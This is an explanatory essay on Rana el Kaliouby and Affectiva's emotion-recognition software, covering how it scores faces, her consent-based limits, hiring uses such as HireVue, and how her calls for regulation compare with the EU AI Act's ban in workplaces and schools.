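# Rana el Kaliouby on regulating emotion AI, and the EU AI Act's ban at work and in schools

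## What emotion AI does and who Rana el Kaliouby is

Emotion AI, which researchers also call emotion recognition or affect recognition, is software that infers a person's emotional state from signals such as facial movement or tone of voice. Advertisers use it to test commercials on recruited viewers, and carmakers use related software to watch for tired or distracted drivers. Rana el Kaliouby, an Egyptian-American computer scientist born in 1978, helped turn emotion AI from a laboratory project into a business through Affectiva, the company she co-founded and later ran. She promotes the technology and also calls for thoughtful regulation of AI. The European Union has gone further in workplaces and educational institutions, where its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, has prohibited emotion recognition since February 2025. How well her position fits with that prohibition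 depends a good deal on what the software can detect about a person.

Emotion AI is different from facial recognition, which identifies a person from their face, though people often confuse the two. Both begin by finding a face in an image. A facial recognition system then compares that face with stored faces and returns a match. An emotion AI system returns a word such as "joy" with a number beside it, and can do so without identifying the person. Laws that restrict one do not necessarily restrict the other. A rule that stopped the police from identifying people in a crowd would not apply to a shop camera that scored anonymous customers' smiles. Similarly, an employer could install a door that opens for known faces under a rule against reading employees' emotions.

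People easily confuse emotion AI with facial recognition in conversation. In *Software that detects how you feel*, a 2019 episode of the podcast *Should This Exist?*, presenter Caterina Fake asked el Kaliouby how she guarded against bias as "a facial recognition AI company". Another guest, Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who tests face-analysis software, had just described systems that mistook Oprah Winfrey and Serena Williams for men. Developers can reduce such mistakes with better training data. Buolamwini then questioned whether anyone can measure an internal state from an outward expression, and more varied faces in the training data would not by themselves answer that question.

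### From a face to a score

Affectiva built its software on the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. The system divides expressions into numbered movements of the facial muscles called action units, such as unit 4, a furrowed brow, and unit 12, the lip-corner pull of a smile. Trained people can code a video by hand, but far too slowly for live use. *AFFDEX SDK* (McDuff, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2016) describes how Affectiva automated this coding. El Kaliouby was one of the team.

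The program first looks for a face and places 34 landmarks on it, at points such as the corners of the eyes. If it cannot place them with enough confidence, it discards the face. Next it measures the texture of the image around those points, roughly the pattern of light and dark edges that a crease or a stretched lip produces. Statistical models called classifiers, which Affectiva trained on tens of thousands of hand-coded images, then convert these measurements into a score from 0 to 100 for each facial action. At this stage the scores measure only muscle movements. A broad smile, for example, might produce 95 for unit 12 and 0 for unit 4.

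Feelings enter at the last step. The software combines the facial actions into seven emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and contempt), following a scheme by Friesen and Ekman that links sets of action units to emotions. Each emotion gets its own score from 0 to 100. Bishay, Preston and colleagues (2022), in *AFFDEX 2.0*, give the arithmetic for a later version, which detects 20 facial movements by deep learning. Each emotion is a normalised weighted sum of them:

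emotion score = normalised (weight 1 × movement 1 + … + weight 20 × movement 20)

Some of the weights are negative. A furrowed brow (unit 4), lowered lip corners (unit 15) and pressed lips (unit 24) raise the anger score, while a raised brow or a smile (unit 12) lowers it. A furrowed brow therefore produces a lower anger score with a smile than with pressed lips. The software also computes valence, a measure of how positive or negative the experience seems, which a smile raises and a furrowed brow lowers.

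The meaning of a score of 100 is unclear. In iMotions' *AI-Driven Emotion Recognition 101*, Affectiva compares its measures to detectors whose readings rise from 0 to 100 as an expression appears and intensifies. Affectiva also describes the scores as showing a degree of confidence, and the emotion measures as a likelihood. These are different quantities, so a viewer who sees "100% joy" on a screen can't tell whether the number refers to strength, confidence or likelihood. In any of these cases, it doesn't mean that the person feels only joy.

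The published accuracy figures are mostly for detecting facial muscle movements. Bishay and colleagues tested their detectors on about 8,200 videos of people watching commercials and compared the results with trained human coders' labels. They measured the chance that the software ranks a face showing a movement above a face without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Unit 12 reached 0.97 and unit 4 reached 0.92, which is very good. They give no accuracy figure for the seven emotions. As Emotion Researcher's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* explains, software of this kind mimics the skill of the coders who labelled its images. Agreement with a coder is good evidence of what a face did, but it is evidence of a feeling only if the coder identified the feeling correctly, which the coder can't check from video alone.

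Bishay and colleagues tested how well a single facial movement indicates confusion. El Kaliouby has described a furrowed brow as often a sign of confusion or anger, and some of Affectiva's partners had used that movement, unit 4, alone as a confusion score. The team took about 7,200 videos of people watching 40 advertisements, 19 of them confusing. Unit 4 separated the confusing advertisements from the rest with a score of 58 in the old version of the software and 53 in the new one, where guessing gives 50. A model that used six combinations of movements reached 86, though the team mention no separate advertisements held back for the test, so that score may be too high. The test also measured only whether the advertisement was confusing, and the team do not report asking any viewers whether they were confused.

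Affectiva also analyses voices. El Kaliouby told Fake that the software tracks the speed, energy and monotony of speech, not the words. Here too, the software uses a measurable signal to infer a feeling that nobody has measured.

### The BBC interview

Fake tried the inference on a famous BBC interview. In March 2017 Robert Kelly, a political scientist in South Korea, was speaking live from his home when his four-year-old daughter danced into the room, followed by her baby brother in a walker. Their mother then dragged both children out. At one point in the clip, Kelly reaches behind him and gently pushes the girl back. Fake thought he might be grimacing, but Affectiva's iPhone app scored the moment at 100% joy, which she took to be joy at his daughter's "charming transgression".

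The app may well have read the movement correctly. Michigan Public's *Family Laughed At Kids' Takeover Of TV Interview, Says South Korea Expert* (2017) describes Kelly smiling at about this point. But neither of his later remarks establishes what he felt during the second that Fake tested. In IBTimes UK's *Man whose interview went viral when his kids burst in*, he says the couple's "first response" was "mortification", because they thought they had ruined his relationship with the BBC. In The Independent's *BBC interview family speak for first time since chaotic broadcast went viral*, he describes a warmer mixture of surprise, embarrassment, amusement and affection, but he is talking about watching the clip afterwards.

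So the demonstration does not prove the app wrong. A man on live television may smile from delight, from embarrassment or to keep up appearances, and his lip corners rise in each case. The app scored only Kelly's face, without information about who had come through the door, and Fake added the explanation that his daughter had delighted him. iMotions, the Smart Eye subsidiary that now sells Affectiva's software, accepts that a machine cannot distinguish between a smile at a joke, a smile for a photograph and a polite smile, and that researchers do better to add human judgment and other bodily signals.

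El Kaliouby accepted it too, in the same episode. She said that mapping unit 12 to an emotion word is "more tricky and more challenging" than detecting it, and that the science of that step is "less well understood". When Fake relayed a worry that such software would intrude on private thoughts, el Kaliouby replied that she could detect a nod or a smile, but "I have no idea what's going on in your head". These claims are more modest than the product's display, which reads "joy", and psychologists dispute how much anyone can infer about emotion from facial movements.

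She had met this difficulty in practice when early clients in China told Affectiva that its algorithm was "rubbish". Her team traced the problem to a slight, polite smile that was common among Asian viewers but missing from the training data, and she says that adding new examples fixed it. That seems plausible for smiles that look different, but more examples would not help with two smiles that look alike and mean different things.

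### El Kaliouby's career and interests

El Kaliouby earned her doctorate at Cambridge and then joined the MIT Media Lab, where she worked with Rosalind Picard, the professor who coined the term "affective computing". Their early project was a pair of glasses to help autistic people understand what other people's faces expressed. Large companies began to ask about other uses, and in 2009 the two women founded Affectiva.

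Affectiva's first paying customers were in advertising. *Reading Your Face* (Hackford, 2020) recounts that Procter & Gamble was an important early partner and took the company into 19 countries. By early 2021, a quarter of the Fortune Global 500 used its advertising product, according to company figures in *Rana el Kaliouby's quest to make more humane technology* (Heuer, 2021). Affectiva then moved into cars, using cameras and microphones to monitor the driver and passengers. Picard left in 2013, and el Kaliouby became chief executive in 2016.

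Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of driver-monitoring software, bought Affectiva in 2021 for $73.5 million, mostly in shares, and el Kaliouby became its deputy chief executive. She has since left that post, and Smart Eye's *Annual Report 2025* does not list her on the board or in management. Smart Eye folded Affectiva's advertising business into iMotions in January 2025 and says the business has analysed more than 100,000 advertisements. iMotions' *Affectiva SDK* also offers the software for driver monitoring and health studies. Scientists still use the software. *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (2026), for example, used it to read participants' faces.

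El Kaliouby is now mainly an investor. XPRIZE's *Dr. Rana el Kaliouby* lists her as a general partner at the AI Operators Fund, a venture partner at BOLD Capital, and co-founder and managing partner of Blue Tulip Ventures, which backs young AI companies. Deque, an accessibility company whose conference she addressed in 2026, says she has invested in 40 companies through the AI Operators Fund. She also hosts the podcast *Pioneers of AI*, which Masters of Scale produces.

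These interests matter when weighing her views on regulation. While she ran Affectiva, a broad ban on emotion AI would have threatened her company's main product. Her work now depends on AI start-ups of many kinds, so she probably has a smaller stake in emotion AI and a larger one in how governments treat AI in general.

### Guardrails, bans, consent and setting

Proposals for governing emotion AI differ first in whether they would set guardrails or impose a ban. A guardrail is a condition on how companies may build or use a technology, such as consent, testing or disclosure. A ban forbids the technology, or one of its uses, whatever safeguards a company offers. A law requiring emotion AI to work equally well on all skin colours would be a guardrail, since a company whose software passed the test could sell it. The EU AI Act contains both kinds of rule. It lets companies sell and use what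 it calls high-risk systems if they meet set requirements, and it prohibits a short list of practices.

Rules also differ in whether they depend on the person's consent or on the setting, meaning where the software runs and who is using it on whom. El Kaliouby's own test is consent. Hackford reports that she regards opt-in consent, which people give before anyone records or analyses them, as non-negotiable.

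The two tests lead to different results in schools and workplaces, which the EU singled out. El Kaliouby told Fake that she was especially excited about education, where software could notice that a student was confused or bored and adapt the lesson. Heuer also reports her hope that algorithms could conduct job interviews without being influenced by a candidate's looks, age or ethnicity. A rule that requires only consent allows both uses if the student and the candidate opt in, but a rule that bans the technology in schools and workplaces forbids them even then.

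The argument for regulating by setting is that permission means less when people have a lot to lose by refusing. A person invited to watch commercials for market research can say no and lose very little. A job applicant who refuses the software may lose the interview, and an employee may worry about what the manager will think. Lawmakers could keep a consent rule but require a real alternative and forbid any penalty for refusing. Someone would then have to check at each firm what happens to people who refuse, which a rule about settings avoids. But a rule about settings also takes the tool away from people who would have chosen it freely, and a ban confined to workplaces and schools doesn't protect a shopper whose face is scored by a store camera without permission.

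## The limits she set for Affectiva

El Kaliouby chose consent as her test when she and Picard founded Affectiva in 2009. She told Fake on *Should This Exist?* that, at Picard's kitchen table, they agreed the technology could go into many markets and asked, "Where are we gonna draw the line?" They decided to stay out of security and surveillance, though she thought the company could have made "a ton of money" there. She described the same conversation in 2022 in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Rana el Kaliouby*. She said the founders' principles were to respect people's privacy and work only in industries with "clear opt in", and gave refusing security work as an example.

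The policy at least predates these interviews. Smithsonian magazine's *Smile, Frown, Grimace and Grin* (2015) reported that she had resisted covert uses such as watching airport crowds, spotting shoplifters and detecting lies. She also had a business reason for it. In Contagious' *Rana el Kaliouby*, a 2020 interview, she said that data about people's emotional reactions is "as personal as it gets", and that the company needed people's trust before they would share it. Affectiva trained its software on such data, so a reputation for spying would have made the data harder to get.

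### The offer in 2011

By 2011 Affectiva was about two months from running out of money. El Kaliouby told Fake that the venture arm of an intelligence agency offered to invest about $40 million at that point, and wanted the software mainly for security, surveillance and lie detection. The offer was more than half of what Smart Eye paid for the whole company ten years later. Affectiva declined. She told Tim Ferriss, in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts* (2020), that the decision was hard because the founders didn't know whether they had an alternative, and that Affectiva later raised a smaller sum from investors who shared its aims.

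She told Ferriss that Affectiva's software could "totally" detect microexpressions, the fleeting facial movements that she associates with lying, if the camera was fast enough. Detecting these movements falls far short of proving that someone is lying, but she said she refused because lie detection didn't match the company's values.

The evidence for this story is mainly el Kaliouby's own account. Matt O'Brien (2018), in the Associated Press report *How much all-seeing AI surveillance is too much?*, describes the investor as a CIA-backed venture capital fund but doesn't name the fund or quote anyone from it. According to her interviewer at Contagious, her memoir *Girl Decoded* (2020) also recounts the refusal, and she told the story again at a conference in 2022. These retellings agree on the main points, as one would expect since they come from the same person.

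Gabi Zijderveld, then Affectiva's chief marketing officer, partly supported this account in MIT Technology Review's *When our devices can read our emotions* (2019). She said the company had turned down business that would have led it into surveillance without consent. She gave no details, and she too was speaking for Affectiva. The refusal is plausible, but the $40 million figure still needs a source other than el Kaliouby.

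### The city that wanted cameras

A later request led to more argument inside the company. El Kaliouby described it at the 2022 Boston conference held by From Day One, which organises events about the workplace. A city that she did not name wanted to install cameras everywhere and use Affectiva's software to pick out unusual and "suspicious behavior". She said that school shootings were a real problem and technology might help with them, but the same system could also be used to discriminate against people. From Day One reports that the company concluded the technology wasn't ready for that kind of use yet.

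This is hard to reconcile with the decision at the kitchen table. Filming city streets for suspicious behaviour is surveillance, and passers-by cannot opt in, so under the founders' rule the company should have refused at once. "Not ready yet" is also a weaker reason than a refusal on principle, because better software would remove it. The phrase is From Day One's paraphrase, and she may have put it more firmly. But she confirmed the debate in her own words, so the company was evidently willing to reconsider its refusal of security work when the purpose was to prevent shootings.

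### Consent and refused markets

Her accounts imply a rule with two parts:

- **Consent:** Affectiva and its customers must get people's permission before they analyse a face or voice.
- **Refused markets:** Affectiva does not sell its software for security, surveillance or lie detection.

Each part excludes uses that the other would allow. Affectiva would refuse to supply a lie detector test even if the job applicant agreed to take it. The company could sell to retailers, but a shop that secretly scored its customers would break the consent rule. Smithsonian magazine describes a machine that fits both parts fairly well, which gave candy bars to shoppers who smiled into its camera.

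Zijderveld described a looser policy than el Kaliouby, who told Fridman that Affectiva did no security or surveillance work at all. Zijderveld said the company avoided such work if the people being analysed had no chance to opt in. Taken literally, this would permit an emotion scan at an office entrance if the staff had agreed to it, and the second part of the rule would then add nothing to the first.

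Affectiva put the consent rule into its contracts. El Kaliouby told Fake that customers who licensed the software could not use it on people without their consent, and Zijderveld said that the company had become much stricter about whom it licensed to. It had once been fairly open, and in 2015 it released a kit that let outside developers build emotion detection into their own programs, and a cloud service that analysed videos uploaded by customers. El Kaliouby told Contagious that the company had entertained all sorts of uses around that time, which she called "a recipe for disaster", though the problem she described was a lack of focus, not misuse.

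How well a contract of this kind works depends on how well compliance is checked. Affectiva can see a face in a customer's video, but it can't tell from the video whether the person agreed to the analysis. Neither woman described any inspections or mentioned a customer who had lost a licence for breaking the terms.

Affectiva's advertising tests are the clearest example of how it handles consent. Research firms recruit and pay the viewers, who must agree to switch on their cameras. El Kaliouby told Contagious that Affectiva cut the legal text to about three sentences on what it would do and who would see the data. Zijderveld added that people quickly forget the camera is there, which makes their reactions more natural. Because viewers forget, their protection depends heavily on the notice they see at the start.

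Opt-in consent is harder to get in cars. El Kaliouby told Fridman that Smart Eye was working with carmakers to move the camera from the steering wheel to the rear-view mirror, where it could capture the whole cabin. The software could then count the occupants, detect someone eating or smoking, and warn a parent who had left a baby behind. The safety benefit is obvious, but passengers may not know about the camera, and a baby is too young to opt in.

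### Schools and offices

Neither part of the rule kept Affectiva out of schools, offices or recruitment. El Kaliouby said she was "especially excited" about education, including the use of software to "quantify the level of attention" in a student. She was replying to Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, who had suggested connecting children and teachers in this way "with consent". She did not say whether the pupil, a parent or the school would give that consent.

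Whether any school used Affectiva's software to monitor pupils' attention is unconfirmed. The nearest documented case is the MIT glasses for autistic children, which el Kaliouby's team tested at a school in Rhode Island. The glasses' camera pointed at the people the child was talking to. She told Ferriss that another company, Brain Power, had since deployed about 400 Google Glass headsets with Affectiva's technology for a similar purpose. These devices were meant to help the child wearing them, not to give a teacher a score for each pupil's attention.

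El Kaliouby was torn about emotion AI at work. She told the From Day One audience that it "could be like Big Brother" if employers deployed it in the wrong way, but that as a leader she "would love to know" whether her team was engaged, whether people were "stressed or depressed or lonely", and whether they were excited about the company's mission. As a safeguard, she again wanted people to know about the camera and agree to it.

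That safeguard would allow a manager to receive either one average for 500 employees or a separate reading for each of them. Staff might agree to the average but dread the individual readings. An average would show whether a meeting had gone badly, but finding out who is depressed or lonely requires information about individuals that is close to health data.

She told Fake that an autocratic leader might use the software to catch a citizen smirking at a political message, and then use the smirk against that person. Although she did not make the connection, the same worry applies to a manager who checks employees' faces for excitement about the mission, because the manager is measuring much the same thing. The manager has far less power than an autocrat, but enough to make some employees wary of refusing.

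### Job interviews and HireVue

Hiring was an intended use from early on. In 2015 Smithsonian magazine suggested that an airline could use Affectiva's cloud service to search hundreds of video applications for flight attendants with a convincing smile. At the 2022 conference, el Kaliouby said it was "actually cool" that some companies asked for a video instead of a standard résumé, because applicants could tell their story. She explained that algorithms could then use vocal and facial expressions to select videos, and a human interviewer would watch them in order.

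Affectiva did work with HireVue, a hiring company that records applicants as they answer set questions and helps employers sort the recordings. In Masters of Scale's *How AI is shaping the job market*, an episode of el Kaliouby's own podcast, the journalist Hilke Schellmann said that HireVue had used Affectiva for emotion recognition in hiring, and asked el Kaliouby whether she thought this was a good use of the technology. El Kaliouby did not dispute that HireVue had used it. She said that Affectiva had explored whether AI could make hiring less biased and bring résumés to life, and that it "did end up pausing our partnership" with HireVue. She did not say when the partnership began or ended, or how much Affectiva's scores counted in anyone's application.

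HireVue has since abandoned the method. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. According to EPIC (2021), HireVue claimed to measure qualities such as "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence", and the group argued that the company's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. Maurer (2021) reports in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that HireVue stopped analysing faces in March 2020 and announced the change the following January. The company cited internal research showing that language analysis had become more predictive, and Fortune (2021) reports that it was also responding to criticism. HireVue now says that it scores the transcript of an applicant's answers and ignores facial expressions and tone of voice. When el Kaliouby spoke warmly in 2022 of ranking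 applicants by face and voice, HireVue, which she had worked with, had stopped analysing faces more than two years earlier.

Her consent rule doesn't clearly cover this use either. Schellmann told her that many job seekers don't know AI is judging their applications. Applicants may also agree to record a video without agreeing to have software score their smile.

### Whether the hiring algorithm is unbiased

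El Kaliouby defended hiring algorithms in 2022 partly because she considered them fair. "At least the algorithm isn't biased" against any gender, age or ethnic group, she said, because "It's blind to all humans." Her own account of Affectiva's early failure in China gives good reason to doubt this. The software misread the polite smile of many Asian viewers, an error that could happen without any data on ethnicity.

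The same fault would do more damage in hiring. Suppose an airline ranks applicants by their smiles, and the software scores a broad smile 90 and a slight one 20. Two applicants may be equally warm, but the one who grew up smiling slightly goes to the bottom of the list, and an interviewer who watches the videos in order may never reach her.

El Kaliouby says Affectiva fixed that fault, so its software may have been much fairer by 2022, but it could still have had other faults. Supporting the claim requires error rates for applicants of different genders, ages and ethnic groups, and From Day One's account of her talk includes none.

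Software could favour one group even if it detected every smile correctly. Daniel McDuff, then Affectiva's director of research, told Smithsonian magazine that older people expressed emotions more than younger people did, especially positive ones. A ranking that rewarded smiles would tend to help older applicants. More training data would not remove this advantage, because the software would be measuring a real difference. The employer would have to show that smiling more makes someone better at the job. Schellmann described the same problem in a résumé tool that gave more points for "baseball" than for "softball" and so probably favoured men.

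In 2022 el Kaliouby told Fridman that her biggest concern about AI was that developers were building bias into systems and then deploying them at scale. She also called it "really dangerous" to read an emotion from an expression without context. She said advertising tests were easier because the situation was constrained and Affectiva looked at the combined responses of many viewers. Hiring decisions can't rely on combined responses, because each score affects one applicant, who may be smiling from nerves.

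The best defence of her claim is that human recruiters are biased too, and software might be less so. On her podcast, she cited a figure that résumés with white-sounding names get 50% more callbacks. When she asked Schellmann whether software could do better, Schellmann replied that the long-term studies needed to answer the question don't exist.

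## Her case for regulation and the case for a ban

Affectiva's consent rule bound only Affectiva and its customers. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, Ford (2018) suggested to el Kaliouby that a competitor could build similar software and accept the contracts she refused, from an authoritarian state or from a company that wanted to spy on its staff. He asked whether the technology needed regulation, and she replied, "I'm a big advocate of regulation".

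### Her statements from 2018 to 2026

She told Ford that she was working with industry groups on guidelines that would include a call for an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) process. This is the most demanding proposal in these statements. Before a company can sell a new drug, it has to show the FDA that the drug is safe and works for a stated condition. A comparable rule for emotion AI might make a company prove that its "joy" score tracks joy, or that its hiring score picks better employees. Affectiva's published accuracy figures, which are mostly for facial movements, would not have been enough. But el Kaliouby didn't say which products would need approval, what evidence would count, or how a rule would stop the unscrupulous competitor. She said that China's government "doesn't really care about ethics" and asked, "how do you navigate that?"

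In December 2018 she joined a panel at a Fortune conference. Moore (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Empathy and Regulation*, reports that the panellists agreed that laws were needed to check the power of increasingly sophisticated technology. El Kaliouby stressed mandatory ethics training for college students of computer science and engineering. A legislature could require this fairly easily, but it would affect future engineers and leave companies free to sell what they sell now.

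She came closest to supporting a particular government rule in her 2019 interview on *Should This Exist?* She said that countries agreed on the need for sensors inside cars, and that China was "really pushing for regulation" of this kind of safety monitoring. Such a rule might save lives, and it would also have created customers for Affectiva.

The phrase "thoughtful regulation" appears in a March 2020 interview with the Egyptian news site Ahram Online, *Rana El-Kaliouby says emotional AI is a multi-billion-dollar industry* (Amin, 2020). El Kaliouby said that the necessary policies did not exist yet, and that AI companies, governments, academia and "other stakeholders" must shape them together. This view concerns who should write the rules and leaves their content open. She listed companies first but did not name the workers and pupils whose faces the software might read, so they would have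 to be included among the "other stakeholders".

She used the phrase again in an undated interview with Meridian Magazine, and From Day One reported in November 2022 that she remained a strong advocate of thoughtful regulation. She told AI Magazine (2023) that regulation should aim to protect data privacy and reduce bias. Very different laws could serve those aims, including a ban on cameras in classrooms.

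She was more concrete at the South by Southwest festival in 2026. When an audience member asked about AI therapy, el Kaliouby brought up young people who had harmed themselves after using chatbots, according to the transcript in Masters of Scale's *Humanize AI before it dehumanizes us*. She said developers should test every new model against safety guardrails "to see if it passes or not", and that anyone deploying AI should run such tests too. She thought an AI companion could support someone at two in the morning, but that it needed human oversight and should not replace a person. She also asked for more transparency about how developers build and validate models, and for measures of the models' effect on the environment.

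She wasn't asking government for any of this, and she didn't mention laws in the talk or say what should happen to a model that failed. Instead, she told the audience to "vote with our feet" when choosing AI tools, and said that her fund turns down founders who have given no thought to ethics and aren't open to it. Both pressures are voluntary, so a developer with plenty of customers and money could ignore them.

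Her remarks on regulation concern AI in general, except for the one about cars. When Ford asked about "this type of technology", she answered about AI. She names no law or bill that she supports or opposes in these remarks, though she may have done so in her memoir or on her podcast.

### The argument for guardrails

El Kaliouby doesn't argue against a ban on emotion AI in these interviews, but they contain most of the material for such an argument:

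1. Technology is neutral, and what matters is how people use it. She says this outright.
2. Emotion AI has large benefits. She says this too.
3. Opt-in consent protects the people whom the software analyses. She insists on consent, but the claim that it protects them well enough is inferred.
4. Developers can correct the software's errors. She says this about bias, and extending it to other errors is an inference.
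5. Governments should therefore set guardrails for emotion AI and not ban it. This conclusion is inferred, and "thoughtful regulation" could include a ban on some uses.

The main opposing proposal came from the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University. Its *AI Now Report 2018* warned that robust scientific evidence did not support the claims made for affect recognition. The first recommendation in its *2019 AI Now Report* was that regulators should ban the use of affect recognition in important decisions about people's lives, and that companies should stop deploying it in the meantime. The examples given were job interviews and hiring, insurance prices, assessments of patients' pain, and students' performance in school. According to a Reuters story on NDTV, the ban was the institute's top priority because the science did not justify the technology and there was still time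 to stop its spread.

Marda and Jakubowska, of the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, went further than AI Now and called on the EU to ban emotion recognition altogether. Affectiva could have kept testing commercials under AI Now's proposal but not under a full ban. AI Now's ban would probably also allow a drowsiness alarm in a lorry, but it would prohibit a manager from using emotion scores to decide which drivers to dismiss.

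### Neutral technology and rival companies

El Kaliouby's first premise, that technology is neutral and only its use matters, counts against a total ban. But it gives no reason to prefer guardrails to AI Now's narrower ban, because a government can permit a technology and still forbid a particular use, as she did when she kept Affectiva out of surveillance.

Marda and Jakubowska would reject the premise, because they think emotion recognition rests on "inherently flawed and dangerous assumptions". If they are right, good intentions don't help much, since a kind teacher who trusts a false "bored" score will still misjudge the pupil.

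Joi Ito said on *Should This Exist?* that even if Affectiva declined a use, the knowledge that it was possible would create a business opportunity for someone else. He compared the situation to that of the early atomic scientists, who later had misgivings but had little power to "uninvent" their work. El Kaliouby agreed that uninventing a technology is really hard, and pointed to Affectiva's licence terms and her own public advocacy, though neither can stop a competitor from offering a use that Affectiva declines.

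Ito's point is a good argument for having a law, and el Kaliouby agrees that there should be one. But it doesn't show whether the law should require consent or impose a ban, since either would bind the competitor. El Kaliouby thought the Chinese government had the most video of faces, and neither kind of law, if passed in America or Europe, would keep developers in China from using it.

### The benefits and the 93% figure

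The argument that emotion AI has large benefits is strongest for cars. El Kaliouby told Ford that Affectiva's software could monitor a driver for drowsiness, distraction and intoxication, and that the car could respond by blowing cold air, tightening the seat belt or, eventually, taking over the driving. Much of this monitoring depends on signs such as closing eyes, so the software doesn't have to judge whether the driver is sad or angry.

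She was most excited about health. Software would learn a person's usual state from their face and voice, then alert the person, a relative or perhaps a clinician if changes in that state suggested depression or suicidal intent. This could be very valuable, but she described it to Ford as an opportunity and cited no trial.

She did have figures for hiring. She told Ford that in a case study HireVue had published with Unilever, the time to hire fell by 90% and the diversity of new recruits rose by 16%, which she found "pretty cool". But HireVue was reporting on its own product, and the system scored applicants' answers as well as their expressions, so the figures don't show how much reading faces contributed. HireVue later found that language was more predictive, which suggests that reading faces may not have contributed much. AI Now picked HireVue as a problem case the year after el Kaliouby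 praised it. A HireVue spokeswoman replied, in Biometric Update's *AI Now calls for ban on affect recognition*, that the technology had helped many candidates by removing human bias.

El Kaliouby also makes the much broader claim that 93% of human communication is nonverbal. She told Ford that facial expression and gesture make up 55%, tone of voice 38%, and words the other 7%. She has repeated the claim for years, including at South by Southwest in 2026, and sometimes rounds the figure to 90%.

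Her numbers match an equation that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian derived from two experiments in 1967. Participants heard single words, such as "maybe", in different tones of voice, and in one experiment they also saw photographs of faces. They then judged how much the speaker liked the person being addressed. Mehrabian combined the results:

perceived liking = 0.07 × words + 0.38 × voice + 0.55 × face

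The experiments were about liking, and they often made the word, the voice and the face conflict. If someone says "thanks" with a scowl, listeners sensibly trust the scowl. Mehrabian himself has warned that the equation applies only when people are communicating feelings or attitudes. A colleague who says the meeting has moved to three o'clock in Room 12 conveys nearly all of that in words.

The mistake makes the benefits look larger than the evidence supports. El Kaliouby told Ford that companies analysing tweets and messages capture only 7% of how people communicate, and that Affectiva was trying to capture the other 93%. Faces and voices carry information that text leaves out, but Mehrabian's equation doesn't measure how much of that information software could recover or how useful it would be.

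People who study or sell the technology also disagree about its benefits. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that most criticism is misguided and overlooks these benefits. Michel Valstar, who runs the emotion AI company BlueSkeye, says in Business Reporter's *The ban of the EU's AI Act on emotion AI* that a broad ban could stop software that trains doctors to have a better bedside manner. Interactions' *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025) argues instead that emotion AI often worsens the problems its advocates say it solves, and calls for US regulation. Valstar's example is a fair objection to banning everything, but AI Now's proposal would still allow this training software, provided that nobody used its scores to decide who qualified.

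### Consent where refusing has a cost

Workers and pupils can't refuse as freely as volunteers in a market research study. El Kaliouby partly addressed this when she told Ford that employees might opt in anonymously, so that the employer saw only an overall score for stress or engagement, or whether employees had liked a chief executive's speech. She said singling out someone who seemed disengaged would be "a total abuse of the data". She also wanted people to get their own data back and, ideally, some value in return for sharing it.

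Anonymity works better in a large company than in a small team. Suppose a manager sees an average engagement score of 70 for five people on Monday, and 80 for four of them on Tuesday, when Sam is away. The totals are 350 and 320, so if the other four scores haven't changed, Sam's was 30. A rule could require a minimum group size, but el Kaliouby didn't mention one to Ford.

Offering value in return has a drawback, because the more useful the software is, the more people lose by refusing it. She hopes lessons will adapt when a pupil looks confused. A child whose parents refuse might then get a lesson that doesn't adapt, even if the school never meant to penalise anyone.

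People also can't choose what their faces reveal once the camera is on. In *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications*, Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues include employee monitoring among the uses that can capture information a person did not consent to share. They also warn of "forced conformity", in which people who are being watched feel they have to act like everyone else. In 2020, for example, a Canon subsidiary in Beijing fitted its office with doors that opened in response to a smile, so employees had to smile to get to their desks, whatever they felt.

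Many people would probably refuse to have their emotions analysed if they could. The Partnership on AI, a consortium that Affectiva had joined, cites a 2019 UK poll in which only 4% approved of analysing candidates' faces for mood and personality in hiring. If nearly every applicant to a company still consented to it, they would most likely have done so because they wanted the job.

Of the four premises, consent is the weakest in schools and workplaces. Even if the law banned penalties for refusing, applicants would still worry about how refusing looks.

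### Whether better data can correct the errors

El Kaliouby agreed with Ford that bias comes from the data, not the algorithm, and said that Affectiva needed training data balanced across ethnic groups, genders and ages. Balanced data helps the software detect smiles it would otherwise miss, but doesn't help it infer what a smiling person feels.

The main scientific case against inferring specific emotions from faces is a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, and four colleagues. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But how people express an emotion varies a great deal between cultures, between situations and even within one situation, and the same expression can accompany different emotions. The Partnership on AI summarises their conclusion as "insurmountable difficulties" in reliably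 inferring specific emotions from pictures of faces.

More data wouldn't help, as an example with invented numbers shows. In 1,000 moments in an office, people are angry in 100. They scowl in 30 of those, and also in 90 of the other 900, because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes. Software that detects scowls perfectly will find 120, of which only 30, or 25%, come from anger. Training it on more pictures of scowls wouldn't change that percentage, because it already detects them perfectly.

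Barrett was still making the case in November 2026. *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) presents her explanation of why context matters and why machine learning hasn't settled the dispute. The article gives the example of software that rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry in 2005, but nobody can say whether the 9% for disgust is a mistake.

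In 2022, Lex Fridman asked el Kaliouby about Barrett on his podcast, and she replied, "I actually agree with a lot of Lisa's criticisms". She said that even as a doctoral student she had not believed in a simple match between expressions and emotions, and that Affectiva was trying only to measure what showed on the face, not to identify anyone's "true emotional" state. She proposed adding context and other signals, such as voice.

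The first half of this reply concedes a lot, since an employer can't learn which workers are lonely from software that measures only outward expression. It is also hard to reconcile with her claim to Ford four years earlier that combining face and voice let Affectiva "truly understand a person's cognitive, social or emotional state".

Adding context is a better answer and should reduce mistakes. Hernandez and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a photograph of Serena Williams. Software given only her face would probably report anger, while software also given her raised fist might report excitement at winning. But they add that no algorithm can really determine how she felt without asking her, and that memory or the wording of the question might distort even her own answer.

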